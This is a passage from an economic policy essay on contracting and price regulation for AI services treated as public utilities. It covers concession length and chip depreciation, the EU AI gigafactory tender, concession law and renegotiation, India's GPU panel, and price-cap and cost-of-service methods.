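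User data should be treated differently. A water company's customer records contain addresses and meter readings, while an AI operator may hold years of private conversations, uploaded documents and customised versions of the model. Customers will reasonably regard much of this as their own, and privacy law may restrict what the operator can pass on. Some documents could stay useful for decades, but a customised model may be useless once the underlying model changes. Automatically transferring user data to the authority would also give the state a record of what its citizens had asked the AI. It would be safer for the operator to let each customer move their data to the next operator and then delete its own copy, except for records it must keep by law.

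A contract can require the operator to train its successors and work alongside them for the last six months, but nobody owns the skilled staff, so it can't stop a good engineer from taking another job. If the model developer runs the service from its own offices, the project company may employ very few of the people who understand the service.

### How long should the contract last?

The invented operator's figures show why the usual length of a concession, 25 to 30 years, suits AI badly. Assume that the $4 billion site lasts 20 years, that each $6 billion set of chips lasts five, and that the operator replaces the chips at the same cost. If it writes both down evenly, the site loses $0.2 billion of book value a year and the chips lose $1.2 billion. In billions of dollars, the book value after *t* years is

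4 × (1 − *t*/20) + 6 × (1 − *a*/5)

where *a* is the age of the chips then in use. After seven years the site is worth $2.6 billion and the two-year-old replacement chips $3.6 billion, a total of $6.2 billion. After ten years the total is only $2 billion, because the chips are due for replacement again and have no book value left.

If the authority pays book value at handover, users only have to cover the $1.4 billion by which the assets fall in value each year. If it pays nothing, they have to cover the assets' full cost before the contract ends.

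| Handover after | Value of site | Value of chips | Total | Yearly cost to users if the authority pays book value | Yearly cost to users if it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $3.0bn | $0 | $3.0bn | $1.4bn | $2.0bn |
| 7 years | $2.6bn | $3.6bn | $6.2bn | $1.4bn | $2.3bn |
| 10 years | $2.0bn | $0 | $2.0bn | $1.4bn | $1.6bn |
| 12 years | $1.6bn | $3.6bn | $5.2bn | $1.4bn | $1.8bn |
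| 15 years | $1.0bn | $0 | $1.0bn | $1.4bn | $1.5bn |
| 20 years | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1.4bn | $1.4bn |

These figures exclude interest, profit and running costs. If a handover falls at the end of a chip cycle, it happens just before the operator would buy the next set of chips.

A seven-year contract without a handover payment would be poorly designed, because the operator would have to recover the $6 billion cost of replacement chips in two years. It would either charge much more or keep the old chips running. A handover payment gives it a reason to replace them on time, but $6.2 billion may be more than what the authority receives is worth. If new chips did the same work for half the price, the old ones would be worth at most $1.8 billion to the authority, whatever their book value. The contract could set the payment at the lower of book value and an independent valuation, but lenders would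 then charge more because they could no longer be sure of the amount.

Taking over after ten years costs $8 billion in all, because the new operator must pay the $2 billion price and then spend another $6 billion on chips to keep the service going. Ending the contract at that point still makes the handover easier, since the next operator can choose its own chips and the two sides have little to argue about except the site. A term of five, ten or fifteen years is therefore easier to manage than one that ends in the middle of a chip cycle.

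Over 20 years, the operator would spend $24 billion on chips and $4 billion on the site. A 25-year contract would outlast the site and require five sets of chips. The usual reason for a long concession applies mostly to the site. The authority could sign a 20-year contract for the site and separate five-year contracts for the chips and the AI service.

### Should the contract include the model?

The authority could also decide not to buy the model through the contract at all.

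| What the contract covers | Nearest familiar contract | Suitable length | What the public has at the end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre | BOT | 10 to 20 years | A site, perhaps with chips | No control over the models |
| A service running a state-owned or open-weight model | Affermage or management contract | 3 to 5 years | The plant and a copy of the model | Someone else must develop the next model |
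| A whole service with a private frontier model | Concession | About 5 years | Perhaps a site and chips | No model |

A data-centre contract is closest to existing practice, because engineers can measure capacity, power use and downtime. The authority could rent the computing power to several model developers, or use it for public research. But it would have bought only computing power, so the public would still have to deal separately with whoever set the model's price and decided how it behaved.

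For a state-owned or open-weight model, the authority could use a contract from the water industry that the World Bank calls an affermage. The government usually pays for the plant, and a private company runs it for a fixed fee per cubic metre of water sold. An AI operator could receive a fee per million tokens. A management contract, under which the government pays a company to operate its assets, usually lasts three to five years. If an operator performed badly, its successor could run the same weights on the same chips. But the authority would have to find a better model every year or so.

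A contract for the whole service would come closest to Altman's metered utility. It might give the public the best available model, but the authority would be in a weak position when the contract expired. The authority would own a data centre that the developer could do without, and customers would have spent years adapting their work to the developer's model. Even if it includes construction, such a contract is essentially a long purchase of a service. A short term would make the authority less dependent on the developer, and so would reserving part of the site for a rival.

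### The EU's AI gigafactories

The largest real test of these ideas involves data centres. In July 2026 the EU opened a competition for up to seven AI gigafactories, which private-led consortia would build and run. The legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), adopted in January 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe the arrangement as a direct service contract for the long-term purchase of computing time. The public bodies would be "anchor customers", whose guaranteed purchases make the project less risky for private investors.

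Each consortium would have up to 18 months to open its gigafactory, followed by five years of public payments. As in a BOT contract, there would be a guaranteed buyer, but the timetable has no stage at which the public takes over the data centre, even though European taxpayers would help to pay for it. The EU would, however, avoid arguments about the value of half-used chips, because five years is also the life of one set of chips in the invented example.

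Public money would cover a minority of the cost of the EU's planned AI gigafactories. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports an official aim of up to €10 billion in European and national money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networks, dedicated cooling and essential software. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, which normally brings the public share of equipment costs to 34%. The consortium pays for the building, the site preparation and all the running costs.

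For the hypothetical operator, 34% of $6 billion would be about $2 billion, or a fifth of the initial investment. The operator would receive none of this until the gigafactory opens, when the public payments start.

| | Medium-sized project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
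| EU money in phase 1, per project | Up to €100m | Up to €200m |
| Further EU money in phase 2, per project | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |

Only the money for phase 1 is firm, and the EU's share is €1 billion across all seven projects. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion. Including matching national money, a large project could count on €400 million, at most a tenth of the estimated need.

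The chip numbers in the table are equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, because newer chips do more work. For chips outside its standard list, EuroHPC JU calculates a score at each level of numerical precision:

*P* = 1 / (1/*M* + 1/*C*)

Here *C* is how fast the chip calculates and *M* is how fast it could work if memory were the only limit, so slow memory lowers the score of even a chip with very fast arithmetic. The final score is a weighted sum across the levels of precision, with the H100 at 1.00. In phase 2, the consortium may not charge public buyers more per unit of performance than the original price. If chips become much cheaper, though, this rule alone lets the consortium keep the saving. The score also covers only the hardware, so it does not help with the harder problem of judging a model's answers.

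Public bodies would receive a guaranteed share of computing time. In large projects, 60% of the initial purchase would go to tools for building and running models and 40% to ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small firms; in medium-sized projects, the split would be equal. If a public buyer needed a large block of chips to train a foundation model, the consortium would only have to make its best efforts to provide one. The 2025 proposal before the Council of the EU also included access for researchers, start-ups and industry, under specific conditions. These rights fall well short of a duty to serve everyone at a regulated price. But a public governance body would have to approve any substantial change in a gigafactory's ownership or purpose.

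Europe still depends on foreign suppliers under this arrangement. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, says the chips will remain American, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. Global cloud companies may also become large customers and keep control of the services they run on their share of the capacity, though the rules on screening users would still apply.

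The competition is running late. The original deadline was 12 November 2026. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported an extension to 3 December after no bids had arrived. Companies often submit large bids in the last days, so the lack of bids alone proves little. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized projects to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to approve their budgets. It kept the 3 December deadline for large projects, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports an extension to 30 December. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to begin that year.

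Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said the Commission had expected four or five interested groups and received 77 proposals for 60 sites. But expressions of interest cost far less than bids. Telefónica leads a Spanish consortium that includes the national government. The telecoms company Telia has joined Nokia and others to plan linked sites in the Nordic and Baltic countries. Deutsche Telekom is still considering a bid but is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

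Some in the industry also worry about demand. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites unnamed industry experts who say very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to a supposed requirement to divide capacity equally between training models and using them. The tender's equal split is narrower, covering only the services that public bodies buy first from medium-sized projects. The concern about demand is stronger, because public purchases would cover only a small part of the cost and the consortium would have to find customers for the rest.

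## How would operators be chosen, and would they keep to their bids?

A government that licenses every qualified AI company lets customers choose the operator. It sets the conditions and checks that each applicant meets them, much as it might with electricians. If it lets only one company run the service, customers lose that choice, and the law usually requires the government to hold a competition first.

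### When the law requires a competition

The main European rules are in *Directive 2014/23/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Concessions Directive. Its recitals exclude ordinary licences, because a company normally applies for a licence on its own initiative and may give it up. They also exclude schemes open to every company that meets set conditions.

Under Article 5, a concession must expose the operator to real risk. The operator must have no guarantee of recovering its costs in normal conditions, and its potential loss must be more than nominal. If a government promised to cover all the costs of an AI service, the deal would be an ordinary public contract, which comes under a separate directive. The concession rules apply from a total turnover of €5,404,000, which an operator with revenue of $2.5 billion a year would take in about a day. The directive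 largely exempts two traditional utilities, drinking-water networks and public communications networks, but it has no exemption for AI.

The authority may design the competition as it likes, provided it publishes a notice and treats bidders equally. Article 41 requires objective award criteria, listed in order of importance, and the authority must be able to verify what bidders tell it. It can test a model's speed before signing, but it can't verify a promise that the model will still be among the best in three years. Under Article 38, bidders that rely on another company's resources must prove that they will have those resources for the whole term, so a data-centre company bidding with someone else's model would need a commitment from the developer for that long.

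An authority may skip the public notice if only one company can supply the service, for technical reasons or because of intellectual property. A government that wanted a particular company's model might try to use this exception. It applies only if no reasonable alternative exists and the authority hasn't written the terms to exclude rivals. That would be hard to show in a market where different companies keep taking the technical lead.

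Under Article 18, a concession can run past five years only for as long as the operator could reasonably need to recover its investment and earn a return on it. The calculation includes investments made during the term as well as at the start. A bidder could therefore cite each planned replacement of its chips as a reason for a longer contract, and the authority would have to decide how many replacements to commit to.

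Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, covers both concessions and ordinary public purchases, and requires a concession holder to bear real operating risk. American cities have traditionally granted franchises because they control the streets where cable and electricity companies need to lay their lines. Procedures vary from place to place, and since 1992 federal law has barred cities from granting exclusive cable franchises. An AI company reaches its customers over existing internet connections, so a city has no comparable permission to auction, although it may control the land for a data centre.

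### Can bidding replace price regulation?

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) that a market with room for only one supplier can still have many bidders. In the earlier natural-monopoly example, a single company answering 100 billion requests a year spends two cents on each. If companies compete for the exclusive right to serve by naming the price they will charge per request, a three-cent bid loses to a bid of two and a half cents, and competition lowers the winning bid to about two cents. Users then get the savings of a single supplier without paying a monopoly price, and no regulator has to study the company's accounts. The argument holds only if there are several capable bidders, they don't collude, and they have equal access to whatever they need to supply the service.

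If the contract goes to whoever pays the government the most, bidders will offer up to all of the expected monopoly profit. The treasury gains, but users still pay the monopoly price.

Oliver Williamson, another economist, replied in 1976 that Demsetz had explained how to award a contract but not how to manage it afterward. Bidders can easily state a price, but the quality of a complex service is harder to specify. Costs and technology also change in ways the contract doesn't cover. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the operator has equipment, trained staff and knowledge of the customers that no rival can match.

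Williamson's evidence was the cable television franchise that Oakland, California, awarded to the lowest bidder in 1970. Construction fell behind schedule, costs exceeded the estimates and the company asked for easier terms. The city could have enforced the contract or found another company, but it agreed to revise the terms. It ended up bargaining with a single supplier over prices and service, much as a regulator would.

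An AI operator's equipment would probably give it less of an advantage than a cable company's does, because other companies can use its chips and buildings. Its customers could give it a greater advantage, since they would have adapted their work to its model.

### What happened to concessions in Latin America

Oakland was a single case, but Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, studied many contracts that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. He puts the sample at more than 1,000, though his breakdown by country and sector lists 942 contracts in 17 countries. He counted a renegotiation only when the parties made a significant change that the contract hadn't provided for, so his figures exclude scheduled price reviews.

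| Sector | Contracts | Renegotiated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 3 | 1% |
| Energy | 256 | 25 | 10% |
| Transport | 276 | 151 | 55% |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 102 | 74% |
| All sectors | 942 | 281 | 30% |

Without telecommunications, where most deals were outright privatisations, the share rises to about 42%. Contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but when the parties renegotiated, they did so after an average of only 2.2 years, and 1.6 years in water.

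Operators alone asked for 61% of the renegotiations and governments alone for 26%. Prices rose in 62% of cases and fell in 19%. Operators won delays to their investment targets in 69%, which is a less visible way to depart from a bid than raising prices. An AI operator could keep its promised price but put off buying new chips or offering a better model.

Some operators have won concessions with implausible bids. In 1999 Azurix offered the province of Buenos Aires $277 million for a water concession, while the next highest bid was $15 million. Azurix soon asked for new terms, the province refused, and in 2002 the company abandoned the concession. A consortium won Lima's airport in 2001 by promising the state 47% of gross revenue and more than $1 billion of investment, and had the contract revised by the end of 2003. Governments rarely reject such bids because they like to announce a high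 fee or a low price, and because officials who disqualify the best offer risk accusations of favouritism.

A bidder that expects to renegotiate can promise almost anything. Guasch concludes that the competition, which is meant to find the most efficient company, may then select the one that is best at renegotiating. He also blames governments that broke price agreements before elections, currency collapses, and officials who wrote ambiguous contracts in a hurry.

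In his data, the parties renegotiated 17% of contracts where a regulator already existed, compared with 61% where there was none. He also found fewer renegotiations under an independent regulator when he analyzed several possible causes together. Lux reports a similar pattern in reviews by the International Monetary Fund, which found that the quality of public institutions predicts results better than whether delivery is public or private.

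Guasch found that, outside telecommunications, governments and operators renegotiated 46% of the contracts awarded by competition but only 8% of those negotiated directly. Guasch argues that a company negotiating alone gets generous terms at the start and so has little reason to ask for more. But about three-quarters of the directly negotiated contracts were in energy, where renegotiation was rare anyway, so the gap may partly reflect the industry.

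Contracts awarded for the lowest price to users, as Demsetz proposed, were renegotiated in 60% of cases, compared with 11% for those awarded for the highest fee to the government. Guasch therefore generally prefers fees, because an operator that has already paid a large sum has more to lose by walking away. However, the fees lead to higher prices for users. For an AI service meant to be widely affordable, a low-price competition with better safeguards seems preferable to a high-fee one.

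For roads, Guasch also recommends a method devised by the economists Engel, Fischer and Galetovic. Bidders name the total revenue they need, in present-day value, and the contract lasts until the winner has collected it. If traffic is lower than expected, the operator gets more time and has less reason to ask for help. Roads last long enough for this to work, but an AI operator with weak sales would have to replace its chips before the extra years made much difference.

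It is unclear whether AI would behave more like telecommunications or water. Guasch attributes the low renegotiation rates in telecommunications and energy partly to competition, because a government could turn to another supplier if an operator threatened to leave. Today's AI market offers many alternatives, but an exclusive concession would remove some of them and could give an AI operator the bargaining power of a water company.

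### When costs fall more slowly than expected

AI bidders face an unusual forecasting problem because their costs are falling fast. Suppose a service costs $2.00 per million tokens to provide today. One bidder expects costs to fall by 60%, to $0.80, and offers a price of $0.90. Another expects a fall of 30%, to $1.40, and offers $1.50. The first bidder wins, but costs fall by only 30%, so at its bid price it loses $0.50 per million tokens.

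The winner now loses $0.50 on every million tokens. If four years remain and it sells a thousand trillion tokens a year, it will lose $2 billion. It can leave by forfeiting its performance bond, the $400 million it deposited as security, so its threat to leave is credible.

The authority can't get the $0.90 price from anyone else, because new bidders have seen the true cost and would ask for about $1.50 per million tokens. If running another competition and moving customers to the new operator costs $400 million, that adds $0.10 per million tokens over four years, for a total of about $1.60.

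Let *c* be the actual cost per million tokens, *m* the profit margin that a new bidder would want, *B* the bond, *S* the cost of switching operators and *Q* the number of millions of tokens still to be sold. Both sides prefer a renegotiated price *p* to a new tender if

*c* − *B*/*Q* < *p* < *c* + *m* + *S*/*Q*

Here *Q* is 4 billion, so the range runs from $1.30 to $1.60. The operator would accept a small loss to save its bond, and the authority would accept a price slightly above a new bid to avoid the disruption. They might well settle on $1.50, the price the more realistic bidder had offered.

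The calculation assumes that every company faces the same costs. If the operator is inefficient and a rival could run the service for $1.00 per million tokens, a new tender would cost the authority about $1.20, including the switch, so it should let the operator go. To tell whether the operator is inefficient or costs are high for every company, the authority needs to know what the service costs elsewhere. The prices that competing hosts charge for open-weight models would give it a rough guide, which a city with one water company doesn't have.

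A larger bond would help only up to a point. It would have to exceed $2 billion to make leaving more expensive than honouring the $0.90 price, but the bidder expected to earn only $400 million over those four years. Few companies would risk that much, and those that did would want a higher price in return.

In the EU, the deal both sides prefer might also be unlawful. Article 43 generally requires a new competition if a change shifts the economic balance towards the operator in a way the original contract didn't provide for. A rise from $0.90 to $1.50 would clearly be such a shift. An exception covers circumstances a diligent authority couldn't have foreseen, but uncertainty about AI costs is easy to foresee. The contract can avoid the problem with a clear and precise review clause from the start, for example one that ties the price to an agreed measure of costs.

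Article 44 requires member states to let an authority end a concession if the parties changed it without a legally required competition, if the authority should have excluded the operator at the start because of certain criminal convictions, or if an EU court has ruled that the award broke the law. Poor service isn't one of these grounds, so the contract or national law has to deal with it.

Guasch proposes several defences that would suit AI. The authority should examine very low bids before accepting them and demand a larger bond when the best two bids are far apart, such as $0.90 and $1.50. It could also charge a fee for each request to renegotiate and refund it if the request succeeds. Guasch also advises allowing no price review for at least the first five years, unless an event named in the contract occurs, but this would suit AI less well. Chips may last only five years, and if costs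 fell by 80% in that time, users rather than operators would ask to renegotiate.

### India's tender for computing capacity

In August 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited companies to join a panel of approved suppliers of AI computing power, rather than choosing a single operator. The target was 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. MeitY (2025) lists the intended users as universities, start-ups, smaller businesses, researchers, public bodies and others. Every user needs approval from the ministry's IndiaAI programme.

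The government made few promises in return. The bid document, NDTV reported, called itself an invitation for proposals, not an offer of a procurement agreement. Each company had to make at least 1,000 units of computing power available within six months of signing, but IndiaAI would pay only the approved subsidy on what users consumed, so suppliers carried the risk of low demand.

More than 50 providers attended a meeting before the bidding, but only 19 submitted bids, according to Digital India Corporation's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services*. Thirteen passed the first check and gave presentations, and officials opened the price offers of ten. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament, that these companies had offered 18,693 GPUs. Of these, 14,461 were already installed, so the first round of the tender mostly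 gave users access to existing chips.

Officials set the rate for each type of chip at the lowest bid, known as L1, and other companies could join by matching it. If the lowest bidder can't fill an order, the next lowest gets the chance, according to Convergence Now. By March 2025 companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 rates, about 4,200 fewer than in the original offers. The average rate was about ₹115 per GPU-hour, according to a second answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), and the government would cover up to 40% of eligible users' computing costs. A user with the full subsidy would therefore pay about ₹69 an hour on average, though the price depends heavily on the chip.

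The government, which was the buyer, put the average discount from market prices at 42%, but comparing a large order with list prices tends to overstate the savings. *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, published by India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), reports that some rates for similar chips fell by a further ₹4 to ₹1,234 an hour from the first round to the second. After the third round, the government asked earlier suppliers to match the new lowest rates. More than 38,000 GPUs are now available through the programme's online portal, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*.

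Repeated bidding largely avoids the problem in the $0.90 example. No company has to predict costs decades ahead, and if one supplier asks for more money, the government can turn to others on the panel. However, the official totals count chips rather than the hours users received, so they are little help in judging how well suppliers have kept their promises.

The drawback is that suppliers have little security. CIO Insider gives the initial term as 36 months, shorter than the five-year life of the chips in the hypothetical concession. New rounds can also lower the going rate before a supplier has recovered its investment. *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reports that bidders in the fourth round complained that rising costs and short contracts could make large investments hard to sustain. Bidders have an obvious interest in longer contracts, but the complaint is plausible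 given the size of some bids. Yotta proposed to supply 17,000 Nvidia B300 chips, nearly half as many as the programme had gathered in its first three rounds.

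## How would the price to users be set?

In India's programme, competing suppliers set the rate. A regulator needs another method if it licenses an operator without a tender, or if a contract lasts so long that the winning bid no longer reflects costs. Utility regulators mainly use a return on the rate base, known as cost-of-service regulation, or a price cap.

### Adding up the costs

Cost-of-service regulation starts from the revenue requirement, the income the operator needs in a year:

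revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Depreciation is the value the assets lose each year. The allowed return is the percentage the regulator lets the operator earn on its rate base to pay lenders and shareholders.

The invented operator has a $4 billion site and $6 billion of chips, which together lose $1.4 billion of value a year. Suppose it also spends $1.8 billion a year running the service, and the regulator allows a return of 8% on the $10 billion invested. Its revenue requirement is $1.8 billion + $1.4 billion + $0.8 billion, or $4.0 billion. If customers buy 2,000 trillion tokens a year, the price is $2.00 per million.

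That price depends on sales. The earlier demand-risk example assumed revenue of $2.5 billion a year, or 1,250 trillion tokens at $2.00 per million. Spreading the same $4.0 billion over those tokens would raise the price to $3.20. A water company can pass on such an increase because its customers can't leave, but an AI operator's customers could switch to a rival, and the price would then have to rise again for those who stayed. Cost-of-service regulation therefore suits an operator with an exclusive concession better than it suits one of several licensed competitors.

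The price would also fall slowly. The operator earns its return on a smaller amount as its assets lose value, so if sales and running costs held steady, the price would fall to $1.78 in the fifth year. A new set of chips would bring it back to $1.96 in the sixth. It would fall further only if customers bought enough extra tokens to use the new chips' greater capacity. The formula repays what the operator spent on its equipment, even if a newcomer could now provide the same service for much less.

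Capital costs would dominate the calculation. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the regulator set the return on that investment one percentage point too high, users would overpay by $380 million a year, as much as if it overestimated running costs by 42%.

In the same proportions, a $10 billion plant would cost only about $0.24 billion a year to run. Most of the invented operator's $1.8 billion would therefore go to other expenses, probably including a fee for the model. If one company owned both the operator and the model's developer, it could raise the fee and recover the increase from users. The regulator would have to compare the fee with what the developer charged unrelated companies, if it had any as customers.

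### The temptation to overbuild

The operator earns its return on plant, so it may build more than it needs. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this effect in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). If investors want 6% and the regulator allows a return of 8%, each extra $1 billion of plant brings in $80 million a year and costs $60 million a year to finance. The owners keep the $20 million difference.

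When an operator buys chips it doesn't need, users lose far more than the owners gain. An unnecessary $1 billion of chips with a five-year life adds $280 million to the first year's bills, or 14 cents per million tokens in the example. Of that, $200 million covers depreciation and $80 million is the owners' return.

The effect also discourages the operator from doing more with the chips it has. If its engineers wrote software that let half the chips do the same work, it would need fewer chips and earn a smaller return. This matters because software has recently driven most of the savings. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that better algorithms have cut the cost of using models about threefold a year, more than cheaper hardware has.

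A regulator can refuse to count idle chips in the rate base, or bring the allowed return closer to what investors require. But it is hard to estimate what investors require in a young industry, and if the regulator allowed 5% when investors wanted 6%, the operator would have a reason to build too little. Economists still disagree about how strong the Averch-Johnson effect is in practice.

### Setting the price in advance

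A price cap removes the reward for unnecessary plant because extra spending no longer raises the price. The usual formula is

next price = current price × (1 + inflation − X)

where X is the yearly fall in price, relative to inflation, that the regulator demands. With inflation of 3% and an X of 30%, $2.00 becomes $1.46. If the operator's cost has halved to $1.00, it keeps $0.46 on every million tokens until the next review, or $920 million a year at the same sales. That is a strong incentive to write better software.

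The cap works well only if X is roughly right. The table shows what happens if costs fall faster or more slowly than the regulator expected.

| Years after the review | Price cap | Cost if it halves every year | Cost if it falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $1.46 | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| 2 | $1.07 | $0.50 | $1.62 |
| 3 | $0.78 | $0.25 | $1.46 |

In the third year, the operator would make about $1.1 billion in the first case and lose about $1.4 billion in the second. Either result would put the regulator under pressure to reopen the cap early. An operator that expected to lose its savings in an early reopening would have less reason to cut costs.

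A cap also rewards an operator for cutting quality. The operator could meet the price by serving a smaller, cheaper model, so the licence has to specify what users get for their $1.46.

### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

To choose X, the regulator would need to know how fast prices are falling, and published estimates differ widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But the models on sale also changed during that period, and the prices of flagship, mid-range and economy models changed very differently.

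*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts for these changes with a scale of model capability based on public benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval: 10% to 59%). The average list price rose slightly, so the whole improvement came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

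Other researchers measure the lowest price of reaching a fixed standard. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of a decline of 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, since 2023. These declines are much larger than Zhu's partly because they are based on the cheapest model that meets the standard at the time, while Zhu averages over the models on sale.

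The price per token can fall while the cost per task rises, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model uses 10,000 tokens on a task at $2.00 per million, the task costs two cents. If its successor costs $0.80 per million tokens but uses 50,000, the price per token has fallen by 60% but the task costs four cents. Gundlach and colleagues, who count tokens as well as their price, found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year.

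That increase doesn't mean that old tasks have become more expensive. A blog post from Redwood Research argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. On tasks of a length that they complete half the time, models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share hasn't grown. Zhu also tried to measure the average cost of a completed task, adjusted for quality, but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen because the data included only one measurement of each model's token use.

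| What the measure follows | Yearly change | What $2.00 would become in three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same models over time (Zhu) | Down 7% | $1.61 |
| Models on sale, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | Down about 40% | $0.43 |
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | Down 80% to 90% | $0.002 to $0.016 |
| Cheapest way to reach a given performance (Epoch AI) | Down 92% | $0.001 |
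| Running the leading models on benchmarks (Gundlach and colleagues) | Up 3 to 18 times | At least $54 |

The last column only illustrates the differences, since none of these trends is certain to continue. With 3% inflation, X would have to be 10% to match the first row, 43% to match the second and 95% to match the fourth. The choice depends on what the licence promises. X need only be small if users are entitled to one named model, but must be very large if they are entitled to a model that meets a fixed standard. If they are entitled to the best model available, a cap on the price per task might have to rise.

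Physical productivity gives another estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. If the price of computing power had stayed the same, the same work would have cost about 43% less by the end of the year. That is close to Zhu's figure, but the match may be a coincidence because the two measure different things.

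Even an X that was right on average would be wrong for months at a time. In Zhu's main index, half the total fall came in February and September 2025, when the data first included cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026, the index showed no clear fall. A cap that fell steadily would have been too high just after each launch and could have squeezed the operator's margins in the months between.

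New models also create a loophole. If the cap covers only the models on sale at the last review, it limits prices that hardly change anyway, and the operator can charge what it likes for the next release. Fixing X for five years would therefore be close to guessing. The regulator has to update the cap with new information more often, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

### Ways to keep up

The simplest remedy is to review the price every year, but the operator then keeps its savings for a shorter time. A software project that costs $600 million and saves $300 million a year is worth doing if the operator keeps the savings for three years, but not if the regulator passes them to users after one. If reviews are very frequent, a price cap turns back into cost-of-service regulation.

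Profit sharing is a compromise between the two systems. Let *C* be the operator's actual cost per million tokens, *s* the share of that cost that users bear and *F* a fixed amount. The price is

*p* = *F* + *s* × *C*

The price is fixed and the operator keeps every saving if *s* is zero, while users pay whatever the service costs if *s* is one. Sharing gains and losses equally around the $1.46 cap gives *F* = $0.73 and *s* = 0.5. When the cost is $1.00, users pay $1.23 and the operator earns $0.23. When the cost is $1.80, users pay $1.63 and the operator loses $0.17, instead of the $0.34 it would lose at a fixed price of $1.46. The regulator needs reliable accounts to share costs this way, so a model fee between related companies is a problem here too.

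Under benchmarking, also known as yardstick competition, the regulator sets the price from what similar companies charge or spend rather than from the operator's own accounts. An operator profits only if it does better than those companies. For AI, the yardstick could be the prices that competing hosts charge for open-weight models. A licence could tie the cap to those prices and update it every quarter, without anyone having to forecast X.

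The yardstick is less reliable for a private model that no other company hosts. The regulator would have to find an open model of similar quality, and that comparison depends heavily on the tests used. Zhu removed six tests whose questions some models may have seen in training. The ranking of models barely changed, but under one of the study's methods the estimated price decline shrank from 59% a year to 32%. A cap starting at $2.00 would fall to $0.82 next year with the six tests and to $1.37 without them. The difference would be worth $1.1 billion a year to the invented operator.

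A good yardstick requires enough companies selling a comparable service, but most customers could then buy from those companies and may not need price regulation. The yardstick is most useful for customers who can't easily switch, such as users of an exclusive public service or businesses that have built their systems around one model.

In *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole consider a regulator that can see what an operator spends but may not know whether a low figure reflects hard work or an easy job. The operator knows, and it has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Laffont and Tirole propose offering a menu of contracts, designed so that the operator's choice reveals how difficult its job is.

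Suppose the operator's cost is either $1.00 or $1.60 per million tokens, and the regulator thinks each is equally likely. A single fixed price would have to be at least $1.60 to be sure of keeping the service running. Instead, the regulator offers a choice between a fixed price of $1.20 and a price equal to audited cost plus $0.05. A low-cost operator takes the fixed price because it earns $0.20 instead of $0.05. A high-cost operator would lose $0.40 at the fixed price, so it chooses the audited price and charges $1.65. The average price is about $1.43, and the low-cost operator, which has the most to gain from cutting costs, keeps all its savings.

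The low-cost operator still earns more than it needs. Laffont and Tirole treat this extra profit as unavoidable when the regulator does not know the operator's costs, because without it the operator would pretend to be inefficient. The menu also becomes less effective when reviews are frequent. An operator that takes the fixed price reveals that its costs are low, and it may choose the other contract if it expects the regulator to use this against it within a year. In AI the regulator would also struggle to write the menu, because it needs a reasonable idea of the range of possible costs.

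### What should the meter count?

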